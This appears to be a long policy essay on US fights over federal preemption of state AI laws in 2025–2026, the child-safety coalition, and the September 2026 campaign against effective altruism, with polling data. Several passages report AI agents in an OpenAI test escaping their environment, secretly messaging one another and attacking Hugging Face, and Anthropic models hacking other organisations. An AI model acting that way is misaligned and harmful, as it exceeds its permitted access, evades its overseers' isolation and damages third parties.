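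Blackburn nearly settled for a compromise she reached with Cruz on Sunday 29 June, which would have shortened the ban to five years and exempted state laws on child safety and on artists' voices and likenesses. According to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, which cites Politico, she also hoped Cruz would then advance her Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which would give platforms new duties towards minors who use them.

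That night LawAI, a group that analyses AI law, argued that the text might not do what Blackburn wanted. Critics of the compromise pointed out that even an exempt law could be preempted if it placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. If a state had required chatbots to check their users' ages, a company could have argued that the checks were costly enough to be an undue burden, and the exemption would have given the law little protection.

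On Monday, advocacy groups passed the analysis to Senate leaders, while Bannon and Davis reportedly called Blackburn's office. Late that evening, Blackburn abandoned the deal and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington, in an amendment to remove the ban. The Senate passed the amendment 99 to 1 after 4 a.m. on Tuesday.

The count makes the ban look less popular than it was, because a few Republicans had decided the outcome before the roll call. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a bipartisan group, recalled in Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that everyone had realised "the votes weren't there". Cruz himself voted to remove the ban, and the only vote to keep it came from Thom Tillis, who opposed the wider budget bill.

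### What the AI safety groups can claim

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), whose president is Brad Carson, later of Public First, did much of the organising. In *Senate Votes Down AI Law Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill*, MacKenzie credits ARI with helping to assemble coalitions of more than 130 advocacy groups and of 260 state legislators, and to gather over 25,000 petitions from voters. These are ARI's own figures, and it is unclear how large its part in these efforts was. ARI also held a press conference at which Republican state lawmakers spoke against the ban, so it was already having outsiders make the case publicly.

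Transformer thought that Blackburn might not have changed her mind without the work of ARI, LawAI, Encode and others. But it pointed out that she had agreed to a compromise ban when she thought it spared children and artists, even though it would still have blocked most state rules on frontier models. Transformer thought a ban aimed only at rules like SB 1047's would probably have passed.

That bet is a guess, but Blackburn's behaviour over the weekend supports it. The safety groups supplied organisation and a legal argument, which worked because it was about the laws she already wanted to protect. It is harder to say how much the argument contributed, because Bannon's and Davis's calls reached her office at about the same time. Transformer had little to gain from playing down the groups' part, since its main funder also funds much of the AI safety movement.

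The "effective altruist" label played little part in the argument. When Cruz withdrew the compromise, he blamed China, Governor Newsom, a teachers' union leader, and "transgender groups and radical left-wing groups" who wanted "woke AI". He did not mention effective altruists or the Republican governors who had opposed him. While the bill was before Congress, Sacks did tell Republicans in a post on X that "Effective Altruist" billionaires were behind exaggerated claims about AI and jobs. But he was attacking warnings about unemployment, and few people could have believed that the governor of Arkansas was acting for those billionaires.

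Opponents of the safety advocates barely used the "effective altruist" label, so the vote is weak evidence about how to defeat it. They may see little use for the label when a bill's critics are mostly Republican officials and grieving parents.

### Why the label does not fit child safety

Garcia describes what happened to her son, and a court can examine whether the company was responsible, whereas someone who warns of human extinction has to defend a forecast. Accusing her of odd beliefs is useless, and a politician who suggested that a donor had prompted her to speak out would look cruel.

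Child protection also had institutional backing before the preemption fight. Blackburn had her own children's bill before Cruz proposed his ban. Common Sense Media, whose founder Jim Steyer campaigned against the ban, has a reputation independent of the AI safety movement. Support ranges from the Heritage Foundation to the left-leaning Center for American Progress. The administration promotes the Take It Down Act, a law against intimate deepfakes, as a key initiative of Melania Trump, so an official who disparaged child protection as an effective altruist cause would also be disparaging the first lady's work.

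The charges of hidden money and coordination could still apply if the movement's donors were paying children's groups. The published evidence shows joint campaigning but documents no such payments. In 2026 ARI and Encode ran a petition with Public Citizen, Demand Progress and Design It For Us, a youth group that campaigns on online safety. The Future of Life Institute invited bereaved parents to its September assembly. Encode's donors include both youth funders and funders concerned with extinction, but Encode is an AI safety group, so those donations are not payments to a children's group.

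Accounts of the 2025 vote focus on lobbying and do not trace the children's groups' finances, so there may be unreported grants or shared staff. Even a documented grant would prove less here than in most cases, because one would still have to show that it led Steyer or Garcia to want something they would not otherwise have wanted.

### "Safety" for children and "safety" from extinction

Another criticism is about the word "safety", which both causes use. The Dossier calls it the "most elastic word in Washington", meaning child protection one moment and the suppression of politically inconvenient speech the next, and accuses effective altruists of using the first meaning to win support for the second. The same complaint applies if the hidden meaning is preventing extinction. A parent may sign a petition for AI safety laws to protect children from chatbots, then find that the organisers mainly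 wanted rules on biological weapons.

The criticism has some support. When Carson explained why the ban had failed, he listed children's online safety laws first, then artists, consumer safeguards and technology transparency. He did not mention catastrophes, although the ban would also have blocked rules against them. An opponent could fairly say that he left out what many AI safety advocates care about most.

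But groups outside effective altruism have also stretched the word "safety." Common Sense Media's *Statement on U.S. Senate Vote Against 10-Year AI Safety Law Ban* (2025) uses "AI safety law" to mean the protections a children's charity cares about, which is how most people would understand the phrase. In ordinary English, "safety" covers both protecting children from harm and preventing laboratory accidents. The laws are much more precise than the slogans, and no court could read a rule about chatbots and self-harm into SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

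The fear of censorship applies more to child-safety bills than to disclosure rules for frontier models. A rule about what children may see is necessarily a rule about content, and critics of KOSA and of bills that require age checks also worry about privacy and identity. A conservative who shares The Dossier's concern has more reason to examine those bills than to examine a law that requires developers to publish their safety plans.

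### The administration puts children first

Republicans were circulating new preemption language by November 2025, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). Trump signed an executive order the following month. The proposals since 2025 differ in how they treat children and in what they would require of frontier model developers.

| Proposal | What states would lose | State child-safety laws | New duties for frontier developers |
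|---|---|---|---|
| Cruz's ban, June 2025 | Power to regulate AI for ten years, later five, or else some federal money | Exempt only in the late compromise, and subject to the "burden" condition | None |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Laws that the Justice Department defeats in court; some broadband funds | Exempt from the planned legislation, not from lawsuits | None, though regulators must consider a federal disclosure standard |
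| White House framework, March 2026 | Power to regulate AI development, and laws that impose "undue burdens" | General laws survive, including those that protect children | None |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Rules on how companies build AI, for three years | States keep power over how people use AI | Published safety plans, outside audits, fines |

The order, printed in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), tells Sacks and another adviser to draft legislation that would preempt state AI laws but not "otherwise lawful" ones on child safety. That exemption does not extend to a separate clause, which sets up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The department could therefore have sued over a state's chatbot law for minors without breaking the order. It did sue over Colorado's AI Act, but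 that law dealt with discrimination.

The order was less favorable to disclosure laws. It directed the commerce secretary to identify state laws that compel developers to report information in ways that might violate the First Amendment. States that require companies to publish safety plans, as California does, could at least expect scrutiny. The order's stated reasons include the cost of 50 sets of rules and "ideological bias" in models, but it does not mention effective altruism.

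Three months later, the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opened with child protection. It asks Congress for parental controls, age checks on services that minors are likely to use, and features that reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm. A parent might welcome any of these measures. But the framework also warns Congress against "open-ended liability" that could lead to excessive litigation, which might alarm someone in Garcia's position.

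The exemption for state laws had shrunk again. The order would have spared child-safety laws written specifically for AI. The framework spares "generally applicable" laws, such as bans on child sexual abuse material, that apply to everyone, whether or not they use AI. A state law that applied only to companion chatbots might not qualify, though the framework elsewhere mentions "particular laws to protect children", which could be read as a broader exemption.

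The Trump administration's AI policy framework would not require frontier developers to publish safety plans or report accidents. Genevieve Smith (2026), in *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology*, observes that transparency is "entirely absent". The closest the framework comes to the AI safety movement's concerns is a recommendation that national security agencies should be able to understand what frontier models can do, partly by consulting the companies that make them. The framework would also bar states from regulating AI development at all.

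Child safety has a weakness as an answer to the label. AI safety groups could use it to defend state laws in general, because a total ban threatened all of them at once. Once the administration offered to protect children and leave frontier models alone, the argument no longer helped defend frontier rules.

### Children's bills as the price of preemption

Blackburn had never opposed preemption on principle. In *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win*, her article about the 2025 vote, she argued that states had every right to act until Congress passed "federally preemptive legislation" like KOSA, protection for artists and an online privacy law. This came close to offering preemption in exchange for those protections, and in March 2026 she proposed a similar exchange herself. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) describes her TRUMP AMERICA AI Act,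 which combines preemption with protection for "children, creators, conservatives, and communities", a phrase that Davis had coined.

House Republican leaders and the White House also hoped to attach preemption to a package of children's online safety bills that might attract both parties, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*. By June, Biometric Update's *White House, Senate revive push to block state AI laws* reports, Blackburn was leading Senate talks on a deal that could include KOSA and a bill to make app stores check ages. Staff from the offices of the first lady and the White House chief of staff met children's groups and reportedly expressed support for both bills, though an official said the administration had no formal position.

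Blackburn's office said her version would displace only state laws on subjects that the federal package covered. If the package covered only children's platforms and deepfakes, a state law on frontier models might survive, and a children's group could accept the deal without abandoning the AI safety groups. Under the broader March framework, accepting would mean giving up the state rules on frontier models.

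Industry's political spokesmen had also begun mentioning children. In Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, Josh Vlasto, the spokesman for the super PAC that opposed Alex Bores, said Bores was serving the effective altruism movement. He also asked whether Americans would rather have the United States or China in control of "protecting kids and users". Vlasto could therefore present the New York legislator's safety law as the work of a strange movement and his own side as the one that would protect children.

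In Utah, Republican State Representative Doug Fiefia tried to cover AI safety and child protection in one bill, HB 286. It would have required the largest developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days. A developer whose chatbot had a million monthly users and was foreseeably accessible to minors would also have had to publish a child protection plan. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill passed a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026, a White House office wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate.

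The passages of the letter quoted by Broadband Breakfast criticized the bill, not the people behind it. Fiefia, a Republican and former Google sales manager, would have been hard to portray as an agent of Bay Area philanthropists. His bill failed despite its child protection plan, and it is impossible to tell whether the White House objected to that part or only to the rules for frontier developers. Fiefia still won the Republican primary in June, beating a sitting state senator with 69.5 percent of the vote.

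### The objection from allies

The Great American AI Act draft, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published on 4 June 2026, forced the safety groups to choose. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), it would have stopped states from regulating how companies build AI for three years. In return, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish safety plans and hire independent auditors every six months. The draft defined catastrophic risk much as California's SB 53 does, but its fines ran up to $1 million per violation per day. A company that ignored one requirement for 30 days could have owed $30 million, while the most it could owe for a single violation in California is $1 million.

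Leicht, who liked the draft, also objected to the content of ARI's advertisements against Trahan. He writes that they ignored the safety provisions and linked preemption to murders and school shootings, and that one ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. Trahan had offered AI safety advocates much of what they had asked for and was attacked in the name of children, so other legislators may decide not to make such an offer.

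He traces this to the alliance of 2025. Child-safety groups, labour unions and populists would never accept a deal that gave up state laws in exchange for frontier rules, so a safety group that needs their support cannot easily accept one either. He fears that the movement's champions will end up behaving like "three labor unions in a trenchcoat". Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, who welcomed the broad coalition that defeated the ban, had said the year before that it was easy for its members to agree on what they did not want but harder to say what they wanted.

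In 2025 ARI had a good answer to the accusation that it was using children. The ban would have stopped states from enforcing laws that protected children, as Garcia and other parents said themselves. People who oppose a bad bill can honestly list every harm it would do, including those that matter less to them. Carson could also reasonably say that he was telling senators which laws their voters cared about.

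That answer is weaker for the 2026 advertisements. The draft left states in charge of how people use AI, which covers much of what a parent would worry about. But the line between developing and using a chatbot is not obvious. If a state required companies to train companion chatbots not to encourage self-harm, a company could say the state was regulating development. In a letter of 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, warned that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court". ARI could have made that argument without a vigil and told viewers what the draft offered in return.

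In *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, Hashim thought the deal might be worth taking, because waiting for a Democratic Congress to write something better would mean losing time. He also thought the argument among advocates mostly made no practical difference, since House Democrats did not want to give Republicans a victory before the midterm elections. If he was right, the advertisements had little effect on what happened to the draft.

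Obernolte and Trahan introduced a new version, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would still stop states from adding duties for AI developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, but a clause preserves state protections for minors. Opponents of the June draft could claim some credit for that clause, although the administration had promised something similar since December. Once again, the legislators had made an exception for children's laws but not for frontier rules.

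Then the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. On November 19, Trahan published a summary of further changes to the bill, which would let any state law more protective than the federal one survive. Broadband Breakfast's *No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) calls this "floor preemption". Trahan had not released the full text by the end of the month, so it was unclear who would decide whether a state's law was more protective. California's disclosure rules might survive under such a floor even without a children's exemption.

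At a panel in Washington on 1 December, Fiefia suggested another division of authority. States would keep children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud, and the federal government would deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He still opposed the three-year freeze, and he plans to reintroduce his own bill. His division would suit most child-safety groups, who could keep their state laws whatever Congress did about frontier models. AI safety groups would then have to win the debate over catastrophic risk in Congress, possibly without the parents who had helped them in 2025.

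## The government campaign against effective altruism in September 2026

Until September 2026 the Trump administration mostly argued against AI rules without mentioning effective altruism. Then the heads of the leading AI companies called for slower development. Within days, the Defense Department attacked effective altruism by name, and conservative writers began to argue that the movement's members had planned the whole episode.

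### From the Hugging Face attack to Amodei's essay

The sequence began with an accident in July 2026, when AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated and found that about 1,200 agents had been passing messages to one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

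On 28 July about 1,300 employees of the leading American labs signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the government to slow automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Encode and another non-profit, Guidelight AI Standards, helped organise the letter.

On 8 September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation on X. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The thread drew 175 million views by The Stanford Review's count, and 27 members of Congress reposted it. NDTV reported that Coxon had left before his equity vested, which makes it hard to argue he was speaking for money.

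Four days later Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay urging the government and the labs to agree on limits to the speed of AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk endorsed it within hours. Musk's endorsement was surprising because in March he had called Jordan Schachtel's essay about effective altruists and Humans First "troubling".

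### The administration replies

Trump dismissed warnings about AI without naming effective altruism. On 14 September he told Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, that robots would not take over and that "the whole thing is a hoax", according to Scribner. In posts quoted in Mother Jones' *The Trump administration's hard-on for AI, explained* (2026), he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He compared the warnings to those about climate change and predicted that people would soon learn who the "Revolutionaries" were working for. He was alleging hidden money, but did not say whose.

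His officials and supporters supplied a name, "effective altruism". *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned*, a hostile account by the pseudonymous conservative researcher DataRepublican, describes how they arrived at it. Right-wing influencers on X asked almost at once whether Coxon's post was part of a campaign. One of them, Kevin Bass, followed the funding to non-profits such as METR, and others who traced more of it kept finding the words "effective altruism". The New York Post then ran a story linking Amodei and other advocates of a slowdown to the movement.

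In a post on X, the Defense Department wrote "Americanism, not effective altruism" and promised that the United States would remain "AI DOMINANT". The department may not have needed help making this argument, since Sacks had been making it for ten months. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". By 17 September there had been a series of posts, and *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described them as casting effective altruists as the enemy.

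Press accounts often also quote Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, who accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm the United States military into submission". Forlini quotes this without a date. The wording fits Hegseth's dispute with Anthropic in February 2026, so it is probably older than the other remarks.

In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Dossier's *The Pentagon, Anthropic, and The Battle For AI Control* presented the refusal as effective altruists claiming the right to overrule the government. But many people who have never heard of the movement, including plenty of conservatives, object to mass surveillance. Anthropic's critics were therefore already using the label for positions that had nothing to do with extinction or the movement's more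 unusual ideas.

### Who wrote the memo

In the week of 21 September a memo about effective altruism began circulating inside the White House. Curi and Caputo, who obtained it, report that a political adviser to Trump who does not work for the White House wrote it. AFP called it "a White House memo" in an article that Khaleej Times carried, and other accounts have used similar words. A White House document would state the administration's position, whereas this was an outside adviser's brief, drafted with Trump in mind. Curi and Caputo do not report whether Trump read it.

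The adviser wrote that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and named Dario Amodei among those who had built the movement's network. The first claim is partly true, since the movement paid for much of the early work on AI safety. The second is an exaggeration, since Amodei was an early supporter, not a founder.

The rest of the memo listed things likely to offend a conservative reader, including abortion, veganism and civil rights for "digital minds". Curi and Caputo note that the adviser did not directly tie any of these to Amodei. The adviser also mentioned Bankman-Fried, without connecting him to them. Readers would have to make the connections themselves, and unstated connections are hard for an accused person to rebut.

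Like Trump's allies, a Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company disliked the movement, telling Curi and Caputo that its beliefs were "crazy" and "dangerous". The donor had a financial reason to oppose AI rules, as do many people who use the "effective altruist" label. The reporters also thought the attacks were worrying for investors, because Anthropic was preparing to list on the stock market. The listing still went ahead in November.

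### The Stanford Review's case for coordination

The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, made the fullest argument that the movement had planned the wave of warnings. Its investigation covers events from the Hugging Face attack to Amodei's essay and names people at every stage.

Many of the personal ties it lists are publicly documented. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, has had an account on the movement's forum since 2015 and spoke at one of its conferences in 2016. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, founded an effective altruism society at the University of Exeter. METR and Redwood Research wrote the first outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and its three authors had all worked for groups close to the movement. One of them, Ajeya Cotra, used to work at Coefficient Giving and is married to Paul Christiano, Amodei's former housemate.

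Those last ties matter because Congress and the press relied on the METR and Redwood report. But the central facts did not depend on it. Weeks before it came out, Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in and OpenAI had accepted that its own agents were responsible. A biased investigator could still have made the incident look more alarming than it was.

Other connections the Review draws are weaker than they look. It mentions that Longview Philanthropy, where Hedley was a director, received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's foundation, but Hedley held the post from 2024 to 2025, after FTX collapsed in 2022. It names Jaan Tallinn as the current leader of the Future of Life Institute, but Max Tegmark is the chair. It also reports that Redwood's head once dated Caroline Ellison, which has no bearing on whether AI agents attacked a company.

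The Review finds it suggestive that two members of Congress introduced AI bills on 23 July, two days after the disclosure, and that Anthropic ranked high among both members' contributors. The "kill switch" bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, did respond to the attack. But Jay Obernolte's FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft that he and Lori Trahan had published on 4 June, well before the attack. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which has links to Public First, ran its advertisements against Trahan over that draft. A network directing both the bill and the campaign against it would have been wasting its money. American companies cannot give directly to candidates for Congress, so such rankings normally add up gifts from employees and from a company's political committee.

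The Review's best evidence is about Coxon. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he posted his thread. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet three people reposted the thread within 15 minutes, among them Nathan Calvin of Encode and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who writes AI forecasts. Because the account had no followers, at least some of the three almost certainly knew the post was coming. Coxon, or someone helping him, had planned the announcement.

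Planning of that sort is normal for people who resign in protest, and they usually speak to a newspaper first. It shows that a few people knew about one announcement. The Review also claims that there was a premeditated effort from July to September. Its own description undermines this, because it calls the Hugging Face attack a "standalone cybersecurity incident" that effective altruists then exploited. If nobody in the movement caused the incident, they could at most have responded to it quickly and with some organisation, as advocacy groups exist to do. Proof of a plan would have to be a document like the email that Bordelon obtained in 2023, in which one person tells others what to do and when.

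In October, a leaked draft bill also surprised some of the people accused of plotting together. Anthropic had been promoting the bill in Congress, and it was weaker than the similar FRONTIER Act. The newsletter writer thezvi, who supports AI safety laws, wrote in *AI #191* that Anthropic's first explanations made matters worse and that the situation was still troubling after Amodei gave a better one. The episode is evidence against a coordinated movement, but it supports the charge that safety rules serve a company's interests, since Anthropic was quietly seeking a weaker law while publicly calling for restraint.

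A similar problem arises over METR, which Anthropic had hired for eight weeks to investigate four incidents in which Anthropic's models hacked into other organisations' systems. Blaze Media's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), relaying the New York Post, objected that METR grew out of an organisation led by Amodei's old housemate. It is fair to ask about such ties with any auditor, but the word "globalist" adds nothing. A useful answer would give the terms of the arrangement, including who pays METR and whether it can publish findings that Anthropic dislikes.

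### Who answered

The most effective reply to the label in September came from Altman, Hassabis and Musk, none of whom was trying to defend effective altruism. Altman runs OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, whose president had been paying for campaigns against candidates who favoured AI rules. Once the three agreed with Amodei, critics could no longer easily say that the warnings came from one company or from people with strange beliefs.

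Their agreement did not answer the charge of self-interest, and perhaps made it more plausible. If four leading companies agree on how fast everyone may go, a smaller competitor has good reason to suspect a cartel. Sacks was still warning of regulatory capture by the top AI companies after the November election, according to McHugh, Sutton and colleagues in *Big Tech goes down with GOP*. Unlike the objection about shrimp, this one still applies when effective altruism is no longer part of the discussion.

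Employees and former employees could answer the charge that AI companies use fear as marketing better than their bosses could. Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google because he thought AI was already progressing too fast and his team was designing chips to speed it up. The newsletter writer thezvi reports that current lab staff feel pressure, mostly cultural, to keep quiet about extinction, and argues that companies using fear as marketing would not discourage their staff from spreading it. The argument is reasonable, though a company might want the fear and still want to control who expresses it.

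Around the start of October a Senate homeland security subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI. Its witnesses included Kokotajlo, METR's president, and the head of Apollo Research, another testing group. Conservative writers had spent two weeks linking METR to effective altruism, and Kokotajlo was among those The Stanford Review had named for reposting Coxon. A pseudonymous observer quoted by thezvi thought the senators of both parties were well informed, and said one asked whether Congress should simply outlaw AI systems that improve themselves. The observer was delighted by the hearing and may have noticed mostly what was encouraging. But Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, took a prominent part, and the witness list alone shows that the subcommittee still accepted these people as experts despite the label. On 5 October the New York City Council also heard from people at the labs and others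 who had recently left.

Legislators were also seeking private meetings. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told New York magazine that about six members of Congress came to a meeting he had arranged with one, and that they asked how much time there was and what they should do. According to thezvi, most of the legislators seeking briefings were Democrats. Soares has argued for years that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, so the members were asking for the opinion that the label is supposed to discredit.

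Even the administration did not treat the fears as a hoax. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and the New York Post, which had published the stories about effective altruism, reported that the inquiry concerned the hacking incidents and companies losing control of their models. On 29 September, five days after Axios published the memo, Anthropic joined Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in signing an accord with Trump on internal controls and outside auditors. Trump then chose Jay Clayton to lead a task force on AI, and thezvi called him "an excellent pick" in *AI #189*.

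The accord is poor evidence that the label had failed, because it is voluntary and a government that wants no binding rules has good reason to accept promises instead. Anthropic could sign it while Trump's allies kept attacking Amodei. In early October thezvi still thought that personal attacks on anyone connected with AI safety were the main strategy against the wave of warnings, and that effective altruism was the chief target. He saw the purpose as "negative polarization", or getting people to reject an idea because they dislike those who hold it.

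### What the polls measured

Forlini wrote on 23 September that anti-AI sentiment "seems to have grown" since the campaign began, whereas quick success for that strategy should have made Republicans less worried about AI. Her evidence was the 63 percent figure on the risk of destruction in POLITICO's poll. A single poll result cannot show a rise, and the campaign was barely a week old when she wrote.

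In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 62 percent feared that people would lose control of AI. The figure was about the same in August 2025, before Sacks's post about the "Doomer Industrial Complex", the Hugging Face attack or Coxon's thread. In a poll by David Shor, a Democratic pollster, 64 percent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. A majority of Americans seem to have held this fear for at least a year, and the summer's events did not obviously add to it.

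Voters did come to care more about AI. Shor said its importance to them had risen as much in one week as in the whole previous year, and he placed it 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime. Earlier in the year, a survey by his firm, Blue Rose Research, had ranked it 29th. So Forlini was probably right that something had grown, but it was attention more than alarm. Even thezvi, who wants voters to care about AI, noted that its importance to them remained low.

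None of these questions mentions effective altruism, and the steady answers could have several explanations. Suppose the campaign persuaded 5 percent of Americans to stop worrying, while the Hugging Face attack persuaded another 5 percent to start. The total would stay at 62 percent, and the label would look harmless even though it had cancelled the effect of a serious accident. The total would also stay the same if most people had never heard the label. To tell these cases apart, a study would have to compare people who had seen the campaign with similar people who had not.

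The results by party are more useful, because the campaign was aimed at Republicans. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, majorities of both parties wanted stricter rules, but an AP-NORC poll found a gap between the parties on how fast AI should develop. The administration's attacks may have had the most effect on support for a slowdown, the idea it attacked most directly, but the gap could equally be older than the campaign. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin cites a poll in which almost 80 percent of Republicans wanted to keep AI safety rules even if that meant slower development. Wiblin hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, which grew out of the movement, and chose his figures to show that a law is possible. Still, anyone trying to turn Republican voters against the rules by linking them to effective altruism apparently had many people left to persuade.

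### The midterm elections

The Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. According to Wiblin, they took at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, writes that anger over data centres helped shape several important races, while super PACs that favoured the industry struggled to turn their money into victories.

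Several of the label's earlier targets won their elections. Scott Wiener, whose SB 1047 had prompted Dean Ball's investigation of the movement's influence, won a seat in the House. In Colorado, Manny Rutinel won a swing district after putting his work on state AI laws at the centre of his campaign. Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from the competitive state of Georgia, warned in his victory speech that AI "risks human extinction". In 2023, a fear like that was a reason to call someone an effective altruist.

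The results for the main AI spending groups suggest a simpler cause, the candidates' party. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, names nine general-election candidates whom the Public First network backed. All four Democrats won and four of the five Republicans lost, so party alone would have predicted eight of the nine results. The industry's network, Leading the Future, backed Republicans in all three competitive races it entered and lost each one. Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from a Democratic wave of more than 40 House seats.

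Candidates hardly raised the label with voters. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, describe winning Democrats who ran against data centres, billionaires and technology companies. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews beat the incumbent senator, whom she called "Data Center Darline". Attacking Bay Area philanthropists would have been a strange answer to these candidates, who were not asking anyone to worry about the distant future. Voters in ten states also decided 41 local measures on data centres, and the industry lost 40 of them. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) argues that these votes are a poor measure of what people think about AI, because some were on bans and others only required approval or changed zoning.

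Surveys seem to disagree about how much AI influenced voters. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. In a New York Times/Siena survey, the subject ranked 19th, according to Blaze Media's *Don't be fooled by Bernie Sanders* (2026), which argued that the technology industry had won. The difference probably comes from the questions, since a voter who calls ten things major factors may still put AI near the bottom when asked which matters most. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), who had reason to claim the election as a win for their cause, wrote in *AISN #85*, the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, that AI's effect was unclear because more voters had cited government corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war.

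After the vote, conservatives who disliked the result blamed their party's allies in the technology industry. Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies told McHugh and colleagues that Americans had rejected "the alliance of Big AI and Big Government". The press was still writing about effective altruism, though. On 9 November, AFP reported that the New York Post was calling it a "wacky cult" and the Daily Caller a "Doomsday Cartel". AFP also found that the Centre for Effective Altruism was answering questions about itself instead of about AI.

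### Tactics and events

The advocates' preparation helped when legislators wanted advice. Donors had been paying for research on AI risk for a decade, so people were ready to advise them. Reading Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had already made Representative Greg Casar fear human extinction, and the attack on Hugging Face gave him a reason to act on that fear. Encode helped 1,300 employees put their worries into a letter within a week of the disclosure.

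The label became less useful because of an incident that nobody had planned. In 2023 a sceptic could call loss of control a story that effective altruists told one another. By August 2026 OpenAI, Hugging Face and outside investigators had all described agents escaping a test and attacking a real company. Officials who wanted to dismiss the fear had to address the incident, and calling the investigators effective altruists did not change what had happened. The incident probably helped the advocates more than any statement about their donors or beliefs, but Coxon's resignation and the endorsements by rival companies came in the same weeks, and no measurement separates the effects of the three.

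The label could still have some effect in the new Congress, because a Republican looking for a reason to side with Trump against an AI bill would find "Americanism, not effective altruism" a convenient one, whether or not it had persuaded anyone else. By Wiblin's figures, a bill that all the Senate's Democrats supported would need four Republicans to overcome a filibuster, and Hawley, Marsha Blackburn and John Kennedy have already pressed for action on AI. But Trump could veto the bill, and overriding him would take 67 senators and 290 members of the House, including 11 Republicans in the Senate and as many as 40 in the House. Wiblin expects large majorities for a few narrower measures, such as making companies protect their models from Chinese theft, but doubts that a strong general law could survive a veto.

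## What polls and experiments say about labels, denials, donors and unexpected allies

In early 2025, about 1% of American adults could explain what effective altruism was. Unless later news changed that, the officials who attacked the movement in September 2026 were using a name that meant nothing to most voters. The attack could still have reached voters through better-known names, such as Sam Bankman-Fried's, or influenced the much smaller group of people who write laws and news stories.

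### How many people know the name

Rethink Priorities, a research group that once surveyed students with the Centre for Effective Altruism, has polled Americans about effective altruism since before FTX collapsed. In early 2025 it asked about 5,600 adults which terms on a list they had heard of. Anyone who picked "effective altruism" and claimed a basic understanding of it then had to explain it. An explanation met the loose standard if it alluded to some of the movement's core ideas, and the strict standard if it referred clearly to one of those ideas or to people or scandals connected with the movement.

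Hardly anyone passed the check of what they knew about effective altruism. Twelve percent claimed to have heard of it, but 8 percent also claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had made up. After the FTX collapse, the polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,000 people and reported that 22 percent were familiar with the movement. Rethink Priorities replied in *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA* that this was "exceptionally unlikely to be true", since it had found a similar share before checking what people knew. The 2022 figures below come from the 6,130 people in Rethink Priorities' *How many people have heard of effective altruism*, and the 2024 figures from *Pulse 2024*.

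| Survey | Claimed to know the term | Passed a loose check | Passed a strict check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, April 2022 (before FTX collapsed) | 19% | 6.7% | 2.6% |
| YouGov, after FTX collapsed | 22% | No check | No check |
| Rethink Priorities, October 2023 | 16% | 3% | About 1% |
| Rethink Priorities, July–September 2024 | 12% | 2% | Under 1% |
| Rethink Priorities, February–April 2025 | 12% | 1–2% | About 1% |

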